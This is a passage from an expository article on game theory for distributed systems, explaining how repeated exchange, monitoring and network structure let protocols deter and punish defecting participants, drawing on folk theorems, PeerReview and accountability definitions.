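# When Multi-Agent Protocols Can Make Defection Punishable

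## Repeated exchange, defection and the threat of punishment

Many computer networks run on machines that belong to different people. In a file-sharing system, each user's machine uploads pieces of a file to others. In gossip dissemination, each machine passes the data it receives on to a few others. Uploading uses bandwidth, and a user who alters the software can keep receiving data without sending any. The system's protocol specifies what each participant does given whatever it has observed so far. Such a system works only if following the protocol is in each participant's interest.

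Game theorists treat each participant as an agent that chooses actions to maximize its utility. An agent defects when it withholds a message or service that the protocol requires, usually to save resources. A deviation is any departure from the protocol, including a false report or a failure to punish. The prospect of worse treatment by others later can keep self-interested agents from deviating. How widely this threat applies depends on which agents interact and what each has learned about the others' behavior.

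### Two agents and one exchange

The smallest case has two agents, A and B, each holding a value that the other wants. Vilaça and Rodrigues (2016), in *Accountability in Dynamic Networks*, divide time into rounds. In each round both agents choose at the same moment whether to send, and each learns what the other did only when the round is over. Receiving the other's message brings a benefit β, and sending one's own costs 1. (Their model also has a cost of receiving, which the arithmetic below sets to zero.) With A's payoff written first, a round comes out like this:

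| | B sends | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A sends** | β − 1, β − 1 | −1, β |
| **A withholds** | β, −1 | 0, 0 |

If β is larger than 1, the exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. Both agents do better if they exchange than if neither does, but each saves 1 by withholding, whatever the other does. So both withhold and get 0, when each could have had β − 1. *Sustaining Cooperation in Dependable Systems*, a doctoral thesis (Vilaça, 2016), uses β = 2. Biologists call a game with these payoffs the donation game, as in *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*.

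In the single exchange, mutual withholding is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only protocol where no agent gains by deviating while the others follow it.

Meeting a known number of times does not deter defection. Suppose A and B know that they will meet exactly 100 times. Neither can be punished after round 100, so both withhold in that round. Both can work this out in advance, so they know that nothing they do in round 99 will affect round 100, and they withhold in round 99 too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, back to round 1. *Repeated Games*, a set of MIT lecture slides by Magazinnik, gives the general result that if a game has a single Nash equilibrium, repeating it a known number of times produces that equilibrium in every round, so long as agents believe only threats that the others would really carry out. If a game has two equilibria, one better than the other,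 agents can use the better one as a reward for good behaviour, but this exchange has only one equilibrium.

Real people may not reason like this. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) mentions anecdotal and experimental evidence that cooperation is likely in long finite games. It also proves that a small chance of facing an opponent with unusual payoffs is enough to restore cooperation in equilibrium.

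### How patient the agents must be

Now let there be no last round that anyone can foresee. A payoff one round away is worth δ times the same payoff today, a payoff two rounds away δ² times as much, and so on, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. One reading of δ is impatience. Another is that δ is the chance that the two will meet again, in which case their dealings last 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. (Vilaça calls δ the probability that the game ends in a given stage. That must be a slip for the probability that it continues, since a higher δ makes the future count for more.)

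Take a protocol in which both agents send until either of them withholds, after which neither ever sends again. Game theorists call this kind of protocol a grim trigger. An agent that keeps to it earns β − 1 in every round, worth (β − 1)/(1 − δ) in total. An agent that defects gets β in that round and nothing afterwards. So defection does not pay as long as

(β − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ β,

which rearranges to δ ≥ 1/β. With β = 2 this means δ ≥ 0.5, which is not very demanding: on the second reading of δ, A and B need only expect two rounds in all. With β = 1.1 the threshold is about 0.91, or eleven rounds. A defector saves 1 today and forfeits β − 1 in each later round, so the thinner the margin on each exchange, the more future rounds it takes to outweigh the saving.

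Ending all exchange for good is the heaviest penalty A and B have, but it is poorly suited to agents that sometimes withhold by mistake. If both instead stop for k rounds and then resume, the threat deters defection only if (β − 1)(δ + δ² + … + δᵏ) is at least 1. With β = 2, stopping for a single round never deters defection, because the loss comes a round later than the gain and is no bigger. Two rounds are enough if δ is at least about 0.62, and three are enough if δ is at least about 0.54.

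### Threats that agents would carry out

Nash equilibrium requires that no agent would gain by deviating from the expected course of play, but not that the others would want to carry out their punishments after a deviation. A protocol can therefore be a Nash equilibrium even if it relies on an empty threat, one that the punisher would rather not carry out when the time comes.

In an example from Vilaça, one agent can send another a file, in which case the sender loses 1 and the receiver gains 1. The receiver can then complain to a trusted third party, who cannot tell which agent is lying and so fines both 1. If the receiver complains exactly when no file arrives, the sender loses 1 either way, and sending is part of a Nash equilibrium. But once the file has failed to arrive, the receiver would lose 1 by complaining and recover nothing, so a sender who foresees this does not send the file.

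A protocol is subgame perfect if it is a Nash equilibrium from every point the game could reach, including points that only a deviation leads to. This rules out threats of punishment that an agent would do better not to carry out.

The exchange between A and B contains a less obvious empty threat. Under Magazinnik's wording of the grim trigger, each side cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Suppose A defects in round 5. B should then stop sending in round 6, but A should go on sending in that round because B has not yet defected. If B punishes, it gets one free message, worth β, and the exchange ends. If B overlooks the defection and the exchange continues, B gets (β − 1)/(1 − δ). B therefore prefers to punish only if δ ≤ 1/β, the reverse of the earlier condition for deterring A, δ ≥ 1/β. Magazinnik concludes that the rule is subgame perfect only when δ = 1/β. Even then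 the rule seems to fail, since in round 6 A would rather withhold than lose 1 by sending a message to a partner that sends nothing back.

The fix is for both agents to stop sending after either one defects. An agent that sends to a silent partner loses 1 and gets nothing back, so neither has a reason to resume first.

The one-shot deviation principle simplifies checking for subgame perfection, which would otherwise seem to require considering infinitely many ways to deviate after each of infinitely many histories. When δ is below 1, a protocol is subgame perfect if and only if no agent, after any history, gains by deviating in one round and then returning to the protocol. Discounting makes the distant future nearly worthless, so if a long plan of deviations is profitable, deviating for only some finite number of rounds must be profitable too. Either the last deviation in that finite plan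 is profitable by itself, or dropping it leaves a shorter plan that is still profitable. Repeating this step eventually leads to a single profitable deviation.

Only two kinds of history matter for the repaired grim trigger. If nobody has defected yet, an agent that withholds gets β now and nothing later, so the threat deters withholding only if δ ≥ 1/β. If somebody has defected, sending once lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and doesn't change later play. The protocol is therefore subgame perfect exactly when δ ≥ 1/β.

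A much milder protocol has the same threshold. Magazinnik credits Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, with a variant of tit-for-tat in which a defector has to send in the following round while its partner withholds, after which both resume exchanging. In that round the defector gets −1 instead of β − 1, a loss of β. Defecting saved it 1, so the punishment deters defection when δβ ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1/β, provided that a defector who refuses the punishment still faces it in the next round. The punisher gets β instead of β − 1, so it gains by punishing.

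### Acting on what an agent has not seen

So far A and B have each known everything that happened in earlier rounds. Now suppose that B has another partner, C, that A can't see what passes between them, and that the protocol requires an agent to stop sending to everyone once any partner has withheld from it. If A receives nothing from B in round 2, B may have defected, or C may have withheld from B in round 1 and B may be following the protocol. Histories that look the same to an agent form an information set, and the agent has to choose one course of action for all of them.

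A's best action may depend on which account of earlier play it believes. In *Sequential Equilibria*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) therefore pair strategies with beliefs. They require every decision to be optimal for the rest of the game, given the agent's beliefs about how play got there, even at information sets that nobody would reach by following the protocol. A protocol that meets this standard, together with suitable beliefs, is a sequential equilibrium.

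A's beliefs about why B is silent cannot be arbitrary. If everyone keeps to the protocol, both of A's explanations have probability zero, so Bayes' rule cannot be applied. The solution is to assume that agents slip with some small probability at every choice, work out what A would then believe, and let the probability of a slip shrink to zero. Each explanation requires one slip, so if B and C slip equally often, A assigns each a probability of one half. If C's probability of slipping shrinks faster than B's, A becomes certain in the limit that B is to blame. Both beliefs are admissible, so the same silence from B can support quite different responses from A.

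### Folk theorems and what they assume

The grim trigger supports one outcome, full exchange, while folk theorems cover a range of outcomes. They start from an agent's minimax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. In the exchange this is 0, because B can withhold and A's best reply is to withhold too. For two players, Fudenberg and Maskin prove that every combination of average payoffs that the game can generate and that gives each player more than its minimax payoff arises in some subgame-perfect equilibrium once δ is close enough to 1.

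With β = 2, the payoffs that patient agents could sustain include 1 each from full exchange. They also include roughly 1.25 for A and 0.5 for B, from a protocol under which A withholds every fourth round and B tolerates it. A folk theorem thus shows what patient agents could do but gives little help in predicting what they will do. Vilaça notes that work on distributed systems usually assumes that agents implicitly agree on the pre-defined protocol.

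Games with three or more players must meet a further condition, roughly that the players' payoffs can vary independently. Fudenberg and Maskin illustrate why with a game in which three players always receive the same payoff. Any two players can hold the third to 0, but they also hold themselves to 0, and nobody can reward them afterwards without also rewarding the player they punished. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium of the repeated game gives an average payoff of at least 1/4. When payoffs can vary independently, the punishers alone can receive a small bonus after the punishment ends.

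Vilaça and Rodrigues list what folk theorems require of a system. The benefits of exchange must exceed its costs, agents must not foresee an end to their interaction, and monitoring must be good enough for them to detect and punish any deviation promptly. The monitoring requirement is the hardest to meet. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that every player observes all the other players' past actions, but later work weakens this assumption. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, proves a folk theorem for almost all two-player games in which each player sees only a private signal, provided the signals are varied enough. In *Test-then-Punish* (2026), players run statistical tests on noisy observations and punish when a test fails, and the folk theorem still holds if the tests sufficiently limit both false alarms and missed deviations.

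Poor monitoring has a price, and Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, put a bound on it. In any Nash equilibrium of a game with imperfect monitoring, what an agent could gain in a round by deviating, averaged over the course of play, is at most

√( δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance ).

Detectability measures how much the signals change when the agent deviates, and the variance is that of the agent's own equilibrium payoff. If detectability falls to a hundredth of its earlier level, δ/(1 − δ) has to rise a hundredfold to allow as much cooperation, so agents need a great deal of patience to make up for bad information.

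The bound holds however the signals are distributed among the agents. In a network, though, their distribution matters a good deal, because an agent learns about distant events only from messages that its neighbours choose to send. Vilaça and Rodrigues object that most proofs of folk theorems ignore this and take the monitoring system as given. Benso (2025), in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, does model the network. He considers players who see only their neighbours' moves and can talk only to their neighbours, and finds that a folk theorem holds if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected when any single player is removed.

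### When the victim cannot punish

With only two agents, the victim of a defection notices it at once and is the one agent that can punish the defector. In a larger group, the victim may never get the chance. If B withholds from A in round 1 and the two never meet again, A cannot punish B. C, which meets B in round 3, could withhold its own message, but C did not see the defection and lost nothing from it.

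Economists have long known that third parties can punish defection in place of the victim. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) extends the folk theorem to agents who change partners over time, where defecting against one agent brings sanctions from others. *The Evolution of Norms* reserves the term "social norms" for rules under which people unaffected by an offence also punish it. Milgrom and colleagues argue that reputation can keep traders honest even when any particular pair seldom meets, if traders know how others have behaved, but that keeping everyone perfectly informed would be prohibitively expensive in a large community.

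So C can punish B in round 3 only if A's report reaches C before B does, and by a route that doesn't go through B, since B has no incentive to pass it on.

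## What it means for a protocol to enforce accountability

Even if a report can reach C in time, it is useless unless A is willing to send it and C is willing to punish B. Vilaça and Rodrigues build these requirements into their definition. A protocol enforces accountability if all agents exchange their values whenever they meet, until someone deviates, and the protocol is an equilibrium, so no agent gains by deviating.

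Both parts are needed. If a protocol requires everyone to send regardless of what has happened, an agent gains by withholding. A protocol under which nobody ever sends is an equilibrium, but it produces no cooperation.

The cooperation requirement lapses with the first deviation, so even a protocol as unforgiving as the grim trigger can enforce accountability.

### A network that agents do not control

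In the model, n agents exchange messages in rounds, over a network that can change between rounds. An evolving graph specifies which agents can exchange messages with each other in each round. An adversary picks the whole evolving graph before round 1. The adversary represents conditions outside the protocol's control, such as the movements of people carrying phones, and need not be hostile. It is called oblivious because it makes its choice before the agents send anything, so their messages can't influence who meets whom.

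That assumption limits the available punishments. Agents cannot drop a defector from the network, and a defector cannot seek out partners who have not heard of it. Agents can punish only through what they send or withhold when they meet. The assumption suits moving wireless devices and overlays, where software assigns each participant its neighbours. It fits systems less well when users choose their own partners, a case economists study with models of network formation.

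Links are private and reliable, so a message from B to A always arrives, and only A sees it. B can send its value to A and withhold it from C in the same round. When A receives nothing from B, A knows that B withheld, but no other agent does. An agent can also punish actively, for instance by sending garbage in place of its value. This lowers the sender's payoff by 1, as cooperation does.

All agents know how many agents there are, how payoffs work and the set of evolving graphs the adversary may pick, which Vilaça and Rodrigues call G*. Each agent also knows that the others know all this. In an overlay designed to spread data reliably, G* might contain only evolving graphs that are connected in every round. For roaming wireless devices, G* could be much larger.

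Agents do not learn which member of G* the adversary picked. Before sending in each round, an agent sees part of the current network, including at least its neighbours' identities, and it remembers everything it has observed. When A meets B in round 5, A may be unable to tell whether B will meet A's other partners in round 6 or never meet them again.

### An equilibrium on every allowed network

In a standard sequential equilibrium, an agent that cannot tell several possibilities apart weighs each by its probability. To apply this to the network, agents would need to know how likely each evolving graph is, and in many systems nobody knows that. Vilaça and Rodrigues avoid the problem by requiring the protocol to be optimal on each allowed graph separately.

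Their name for the resulting concept is G*-OAPE, and "oblivious-adversary equilibrium" is a plainer one. A protocol σ* qualifies if, for some consistent beliefs about earlier play,

u(σ* | G, I) ≥ u(σ*, with agent i switching to σᵢ | G, I)

for every evolving graph G in G*, every agent i, every alternative strategy σᵢ and every information set I that i could reach on G. Both sides are i's expected discounted payoff from that point on.

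The inequality still involves probabilities, because the protocol may make random choices and i may be unsure what others have done, but it attaches none to the choice of network. If the inequality holds on each graph, it also holds for any weighted average of them, so an agent has no reason to deviate whatever it believes about which networks are likely. An agent that finds out which graph the adversary picked has no reason to deviate either, because the inequality also covers any strategy σᵢ tailored to that graph.

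As in any sequential equilibrium, the requirement also holds after deviations, so it covers agents who are supposed to punish or pass on a report. For a fixed graph, the one-shot deviation principle still holds, with almost the same proof.

This makes oblivious-adversary equilibrium a demanding concept. Suppose that agent A saves 1 now by defecting, and that its observations so far fit two evolving graphs. On one, a punisher meets A soon and inflicts a discounted loss of 3. On the other, nobody who has heard of the defection ever meets A. If A considers the two graphs equally likely, its expected loss of 1.5 exceeds the 1 it saves, so it does not defect. The protocol is still not an oblivious-adversary equilibrium, because A would gain 1 by defecting on the graph without a punisher.

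A single graph in G* can thus disqualify a protocol that would deter defection on almost all the others. If G* contained every evolving graph, it would include one on which A and B meet once and then neither meets anyone again, and no protocol could induce them to exchange there. Vilaça and Rodrigues's impossibility proofs therefore rule out only a guarantee that holds on every allowed graph. Designers who know how likely different networks are may still be able to deter defection on the likely ones.

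### Detection

Many writers use "accountability" to mean something other than deterrence. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) describes it as a relation between those who give an account and those who receive it, and lists improving the system as a key outcome. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) divides responsibility for each outcome into shares that must add up to 1. Computer security definitions are closer to Vilaça and Rodrigues's, but most concern finding out who broke the rules.

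*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes an accountable system as one that keeps a record of every node's actions, which no node can falsify unnoticed or later disown. Each node (a participating machine) logs the messages it sends and receives. For every entry, it computes a hash, a short code based on that entry and the previous hash, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. With each message or acknowledgement, a node sends a signed copy of its current hash, which commits it to everything in its log up to that point.

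A node's witnesses are other nodes that collect its signed hashes, fetch its log, and replay the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the software. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the witnesses have proof of a fault that any other node can check. They also have proof if the log does not match a signed hash, or if the node has kept different versions of its log for different partners.

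Haeberlen and colleagues prove that no correct node ever exposes another correct node. They also prove that if a fault's effects reach a correct node, every correct node eventually exposes or permanently suspects the culprit or an accomplice.

It is harder to prove that a node ignored a message than that it sent a wrong one, because on the internet a missing reply may just be late. A node that ignores messages is therefore suspected but not exposed, and it can clear itself by acknowledging them. Haeberlen and colleagues suggest that correct nodes communicate only with nodes they do not suspect, which would isolate a silent node until it complied.

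That would be a punishment, but PeerReview relies on correct nodes to carry it out whether or not this serves their interests, and on every faulty node having at least one correct witness. The model of Vilaça and Rodrigues does not assume that any agent is correct, so a witness would need an incentive to fetch and replay logs. However, PeerReview can handle broken machines and attackers who do not care what they lose, and no equilibrium argument covers those cases.

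Haeberlen and colleagues write only that the threat of exclusion may discourage freeloading. The project's web page at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) makes the stronger claim that an accountability system discourages selfish behaviour because it is certain to detect all faults eventually. That conclusion follows only if detection leads to a loss for the defector, and that loss comes soon enough that, after discounting, it still exceeds the gain from defecting.

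### Blame

*Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proposes a definition meant to be general enough to measure how much accountability a protocol provides, and tries it on protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) builds on this approach, in which a procedure called a judge examines evidence and must issue a verdict whenever a security goal, such as a correct vote count, is not met. The verdict must be fair, meaning it never blames honest parties.

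Verdicts are logical formulas, so they can be more or less specific. The verdict "B misbehaved" provides what Graf and colleagues call individual accountability, while "A or B misbehaved" is weaker. When a message is withheld, the weaker verdict is often the best available. If A tells C that B sent nothing over the private link between A and B, C cannot tell whether A is lying, so C can fairly conclude only that one of them misbehaved.

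Even a precise verdict may not settle what to punish. *Programs as Actual Causes* (Datta, Garg and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes between deviating from a protocol and causing the harm. In its example, a user checks a server's key with three notaries and accepts it if a majority vouch for it. All three falsely vouch for an impostor's key. Since two lies would have been enough, the analysis finds three separate causes, and in each one a different notary counts as having merely let the protocol proceed.

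Datta and colleagues suggest that causing harm may deserve a heavier penalty than deviating from the protocol. Deterrence still requires some penalty for the deviation itself. If punishers spared anyone whose lie wasn't needed to cause the harm, each of the three notaries could avoid punishment by pointing to the other two.

Kuesters and colleagues want accountability partly for deterrence, because it gives parties a strong incentive to follow the protocol. Graf and colleagues recommend checking deterrence separately, after the security proof. In this check, an honest party's payoff is its profit from running the protocol, minus the cost of disclosing evidence and the loss from false accusations. That payoff must be at least zero, or honest parties will not take part, and at least as large as what a party would net by misbehaving, after penalties.

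Sometimes the punishment clearly outweighs the temptation to cheat. Certificate authorities, the companies that vouch for websites' keys, usually have to close once others catch them misbehaving. But the temptation depends on the setting. Tampering with a public bulletin board is worth far more when the board is used in a major election than when it is one of several redundant backups.

In this calculation the penalty is a given number, which might come from a contract or a lost reputation. In an exchange network without courts or contracts, the penalty is how other agents later treat the defector, so its size depends on which agents the defector meets and whether they want to punish.

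### Punishment

In *Towards a Formal Model of Accountability*, Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Wright (2011) object that approaches like that of Kuesters and colleagues identify culprits but leave punishment outside the system. They call an entity accountable for obeying a policy if, whenever it violates the policy, there is a non-zero chance that it is or could be punished. Punishment means that the violator ends up worse off than if it had complied.

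Bad luck should not count as punishment, and a punisher should not have to undo a violator's unrelated good luck. If a defector wins a lottery and then pays a fine, we should therefore compare their outcome with a history that includes the lottery win but neither the defection nor anything it caused. The fine must also be a response to the violation.

A protocol can punish defection without anyone having to impose the punishment. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the policy is to bid one's true value, and a bidder who values the item at 10 bids 6. If her rival bids 8, she loses an item she could have bought for 8, forgoing a gain of 2. If she instead bids 14 and her rival bids 12, she pays 12 for something worth 10 to her. Lying makes no difference when the rival's bid falls outside the range between her true value and her false bid.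 But as long as every rival bid is possible, lying lowers her expected payoff, even though nobody finds out that she lied.

A non-zero chance of punishment may be far too small to deter anyone. Suppose a defection saves 1 and carries a 1% chance of a fine of 5. The fine leaves a defector 4 worse off than compliance would have, so it is a punishment and the defector counts as accountable. But the average fine is only 0.05, so defection is still profitable. Feigenbaum and colleagues don't set a minimum probability of punishment, though they mention one half as a possibility. Even one half would not always deter defection, since a fine of 1.5 imposed half the time costs 0.75 on average, less than the 1 saved.

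Feigenbaum and colleagues also give an example in which nine agents in ten would lose 1 by violating the policy and one in ten would gain 8. The average effect of a violation is a loss of 0.1, which meets their definition of automatic punishment. But each agent knows which kind it is, so those who would gain will violate the policy. Universal compliance is therefore not an equilibrium, which requires that no individual agent gain by deviating. They acknowledge that their notion is broad and say it could equally well be called "deterrability."

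### Two cases that separate the definitions

Suppose B withholds from A in round 1. A obtains proof and shows it to C and D, and all three correctly blame B. From then on B exchanges only with E and F, who can receive messages from the others only through B. B keeps what it saved by withholding, even though everyone who has heard of the defection knows that B committed it.

Suppose the members of a community meet new partners every round and cannot recognise them, and each member stops sending to everyone once any partner has withheld from it. A single defection then spreads through the community, which economists call contagion. The original defector can lose more from the collapse of exchange than it saved by withholding, even though nobody ever learns who it was.

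| Definition | B is known as a defector but never meets a punisher | Contagion among anonymous agents |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (Haeberlen and colleagues) | Met for all agents that the evidence can reach | Not met |
| Correct blame (Kuesters and colleagues) | Met | Met only weakly: "someone misbehaved" |
| Possible punishment (Feigenbaum and colleagues) | Not met | Met |
| Enforced accountability (Vilaça and Rodrigues) | Not met | Met if no agent gains by deviating |

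Knowing who defected is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for deterrence, but it can help punishers spare everyone else. Agents in Vilaça and Rodrigues's model know their neighbours' identities, so the model does not cover the anonymous community, although the two-part definition still applies to it.

### Other equilibria and joint deviations

Even if a system has a protocol that enforces accountability, its agents might not cooperate. If every agent expects all the others to withhold forever, an agent that sends loses 1, receives nothing and changes nobody's later behaviour. This is true on every evolving graph, so universal defection is an oblivious-adversary equilibrium regardless of what G* contains.

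Vilaça concludes that equilibrium protocols are guaranteed to sustain cooperation because no agent has an incentive to deviate. The guarantee depends on each agent expecting the others to follow the same protocol, though more patient agents need less confidence in this. Under the repaired grim trigger with β = 2 and δ = 0.9, full exchange is worth 10 to each agent. If B thinks that A will follow the protocol with probability p and will otherwise never send, following it gives B 10p − (1 − p) on average, while never sending gives 2p. B should therefore follow it if p is at least 1/9. If δ is only 0.5, just enough to deter defection, B has to be certain that A will follow the protocol.

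The inequality that defines the equilibrium also covers only deviations by a single agent. Any number of agents may have deviated earlier, but from the current round onward each agent assumes that all the others will follow the protocol. A protocol can therefore be an oblivious-adversary equilibrium even if two agents could do better by deviating together. Suppose C is supposed to punish B and would be punished for failing to do so. If C spares B and B follows the protocol, B reports C, and C ends up worse off. But B would rather not report C, and if the two agree to keep quiet, they can go on exchanging as if nothing had happened.

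## Fixed networks: how news of a defection reaches other agents

When links never change, the victim of a defection meets the defector again in the next round. If agents exchange values in pairs and can treat each neighbour differently, each pair can run its own grim trigger. Full exchange is then an equilibrium on any fixed network as long as δ ≥ 1/β, and nobody needs to hear about other agents' defections. In the survey *Repeated Games and Networks*, Nava (2015) notes that a folk theorem holds trivially for games of this kind.

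News of a defection matters more when one action affects many agents at once, because the agents who see the defection may be unable to punish it by themselves. It also matters when agents receive the same data from several neighbours, because losing one neighbour then does a defector very little harm.

### A line and a ring of four agents

Suppose four agents form a line, A–B–C–D. Each sees what its neighbours do and can talk only to them. A has a job to do each round that lowers its payoff by 1, and only B can tell whether A has done it. B cannot punish A, but in every round C gives a reward worth 4 to either A or B.

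If A skips the job, B can report this to C. But B can also send the same report when A has done the job, while telling A that all is well. C cannot check the report, because any denial from A has to pass through B. C receives the same messages in both cases, so it must respond the same way.

Suppose A receives a share q of the rewards when B reports nothing, and a share p once B starts complaining. Deterring A from defecting requires 4p ≤ 4q − 1, so p must be less than q. Deterring B from complaining falsely requires 4(1 − p) ≤ 4(1 − q), so p must be at least q. No value of p satisfies both conditions, however patient the agents are. D cannot help, because everything it knows about A has come through B and C.

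Linking D to A turns the line into a ring. D can now see A's work too, so news of a defection by A reaches C through both B and D. B can no longer suppress the news by keeping quiet, and if B invents a defection, D will contradict B.

Renault and Tomala (1998) prove a general version of this in *Repeated proximity games*. When each agent sees only the moves of certain others, a folk theorem holds for every payoff function if and only if the network is 2-connected. In a working-paper version, they explain this condition as meaning that no agent is essential for communication. B and C are both essential in the line, but no agent is essential in the ring.

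The theorem covers every payoff function, so a network that isn't 2-connected must fail for some games but not necessarily for all. The line, for example, fails in the game with C's rewards but works for pairwise exchange.

### What to make of conflicting reports

The ring gives C two reports, but they may disagree. If B says that A defected and D says that A did the job, C knows that one of them is lying but not which one, assuming that no more than one agent deviates at a time. Similarly, if A and B accuse each other, a distant agent can't tell which of them is lying.

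One response is to punish both. Ben-Porath and Kahneman (1996), in *Communication in Repeated Games with Partial Monitoring*, study agents who can make public announcements. They find that sufficiently patient agents can sustain any individually rational payoffs if at least two others observe each agent. According to Nava, the second observer lets the group penalise inconsistent announcements, so a witness who expects the other to tell the truth has no reason to lie. If agents do not discount the future, one observer is enough.

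*Local Communication in Repeated Games with Local Monitoring* (Laclau, 2012) uses joint punishment in a ring of four agents with an extra link between B and D. The link lets all four agents hear what both B and D say about A. If B and D disagree, the group slightly lowers both agents' later payoffs.

If B is already suffering a harsh punishment, it may falsely accuse A to bring about a switch to the milder one. Laclau's protocol therefore restarts B's harsh punishment if B accuses A and D does not. But D may benefit from punishing B, which would give it a reason not to report a real defection by A, so the protocol gives D a bonus for reporting one.

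In the plain ring, B cannot hear D, so it does not know whether their reports conflict. A and C could tell it, but their accounts might conflict too. Laclau solves this by giving C a way to find out who lied.

Each agent sends the same message to both neighbours and attaches a fresh random number, called a key. A and C therefore know B's key for each round, but D does not. Suppose A defects, and in the next round D reports it while B covers for A. The protocol then runs as follows.

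1. In round 2 after the defection, A confesses and passes on B's key from round 1, as a sign that B lied.
2. In round 3, D passes this key to C.
3. C compares it with the key that came with B's message. D could not have guessed the number, so a match tells C to disregard B and believe D.

Any of these steps could go wrong, since a different agent may deviate in each round. If A refuses to confess in round 2, B and D must both be honest in that round, and C accepts whatever both its neighbours say at the same time. If D fails to pass on the key in round 3, A exposes D in the same way in round 4. C has the right answer by round 5 at the latest.

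Sending the same message to both neighbours is essential because if B could accuse A in private, A wouldn't know there was a lie to expose.

### From one ring to any 2-connected network

In a 2-connected network with at least three agents, any two agents lie on a common ring. Benso uses this fact to extend the method of keys. He divides the time after a defection into blocks of 2m − 3 rounds, where m is the number of agents on the longest ring. An agent accepts a report if one neighbour repeats it in m − 1 rounds of a block, unless the key from the first of those rounds has meanwhile arrived from another neighbour.

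The proof has two parts, and both count lies.

Agents do not come to believe false news of a defection. A liar has to lie in m − 1 rounds to be believed, and since only one agent deviates per round, all the others are honest in those rounds. The liar's key passes through at most m − 2 agents on its way round the ring, so it arrives in time to stop the lie from being believed.

True news of a defection travels round the ring in both directions. Stopping it on one side takes at least m − 1 lies, told by the last informed agent on that side or the one behind it. Stopping it on both sides takes at least 2m − 2 lies, which is one more than the number of rounds in the block, so at least one more agent learns of the defection in each block.

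Every agent knows of the defection after at most 1 + (m − 3)(2m − 3) rounds, which is 6 for a ring of four agents and 120 for a ring of ten. The punishment and the punishers' bonus then follow much as in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof. The theorem still holds with a delay of 120 rounds because it only covers agents with δ close enough to 1, but such a delay would matter a great deal in a real system.

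The second count assumes that different agents are behind the two ends of the news. Just after the defection, the defector is behind both ends and could try to discredit both witnesses in a single round. Benso's proof does not seem to cover this case. Laclau's protocol covers it for four agents, since C believes two neighbours who agree.

### When agents see only their own payoffs

So far, an agent could see which of its neighbours had defected. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, considers agents who see only their own payoffs, which depend on what they and their neighbours do. Any neighbour's deviation changes an agent's payoff, but the agent may not know which neighbour deviated. Agents can message anyone, privately or publicly. A folk theorem then holds if and only if no two agents have the same neighbours, not counting each other.

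One of Laclau's examples shows how two agents with the same neighbours can escape punishment. It has three agents in a line, A–B–C, plus two bystanders who notice nothing useful and are left out here. In each round B serves either A or C. The one it serves gets 2 for cooperating or 6 for defecting, and the other gets 0. B gets 1 if A and C make the same choice and 0 if they don't. If A and C always cooperate and B serves each of them half the time, all three average 1.

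Suppose that A instead defects in a random half of the rounds and claims to be cooperating. B's payoff is now 1 about half the time, as it would be if C were doing this. B can't tell which of them is defecting, so it has to respond the same way in both cases. If B serves A in a share s of the rounds, A averages 4s by defecting, and C would average 4(1 − s) if it were the defector. These averages add up to 4, so punishing one suspect rewards the other, and one of them can average at least 2 by defecting, which is twice what it gets by cooperating.

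When two agents have different neighbours, an agent that neighbours only one of them can tell which one deviated. In the line A–B–C–D, if B's payoff changes unexpectedly, B suspects A and C. D is a neighbour of C but not of A, so D can tell from its own payoff whether C was responsible. D might lie, so the protocol also calls for deviators to confess. Each agent publicly lists the agents it considers innocent, and anyone listed by two different agents is cleared.

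This still leaves a problem at the end of the line. If B says that A defected and A denies it, C and D cannot tell who is lying. The group can punish both, because no agent is a neighbour of both A and B, so nobody has to choose which suspect to hurt. A and C act against B, while B acts against A.

The ring of four fails Laclau's condition, since A and C both have B and D as neighbours. A fully connected network fails too. Extra links can therefore make punishment harder by giving each agent more suspects without adding anyone who can tell them apart.

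### Why the conditions differ

| | What an agent sees | Who hears its messages | Condition for a folk theorem | Line of four | Ring of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben-Porath and Kahneman | Moves of those it observes | Everyone | Two observers for each agent (sufficient) | Not met | Met |
| Renault and Tomala | Moves of those it observes | No separate messages | 2-connected | Not met | Met |
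| Benso | Neighbours' moves | Neighbours | 2-connected | Not met | Met |
| Laclau, agents who see only payoffs | Its own payoff | Anyone | No two agents with the same neighbours | Met | Not met |

Public announcements explain why the first two conditions differ. If two groups of three share one member and have links only inside each group, everyone has at least two observers, so Ben-Porath and Kahneman's condition holds. The network is not 2-connected, because news sent along the links can pass between the groups only through the shared member, but that doesn't matter if everyone can hear every announcement.

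The choice of solution concept changes the proofs more than it changes the network conditions. Renault and Tomala's main theorem is about Nash equilibrium without discounting. Nava points out that agents can then use their moves as signals for any finite number of rounds without reducing their long-run payoffs, and that punishing need not be in the punishers' interest. Benso requires perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which, as in sequential equilibrium, agents must act optimally even after deviations. Benso meets this stricter requirement under the same network condition by giving punishers bonuses and letting agents send messages that are separate from their moves and don't affect payoffs.

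Laclau's condition is so different because the agents in that model cannot see who did what. It also requires payoffs to depend only on neighbours' actions, so that a change in an agent's payoff narrows down who could have defected.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity in gossip

These theorems assume agents are as patient as necessary. A designer may care more about how valuable a message has to be before agents will forward it. *On the Effectiveness of Punishments in a Repeated Epidemic Dissemination Game* (Vilaça and Rodrigues, 2013) answers this question for gossip, where a source sends out messages and each agent forwards them to each neighbour with some probability.

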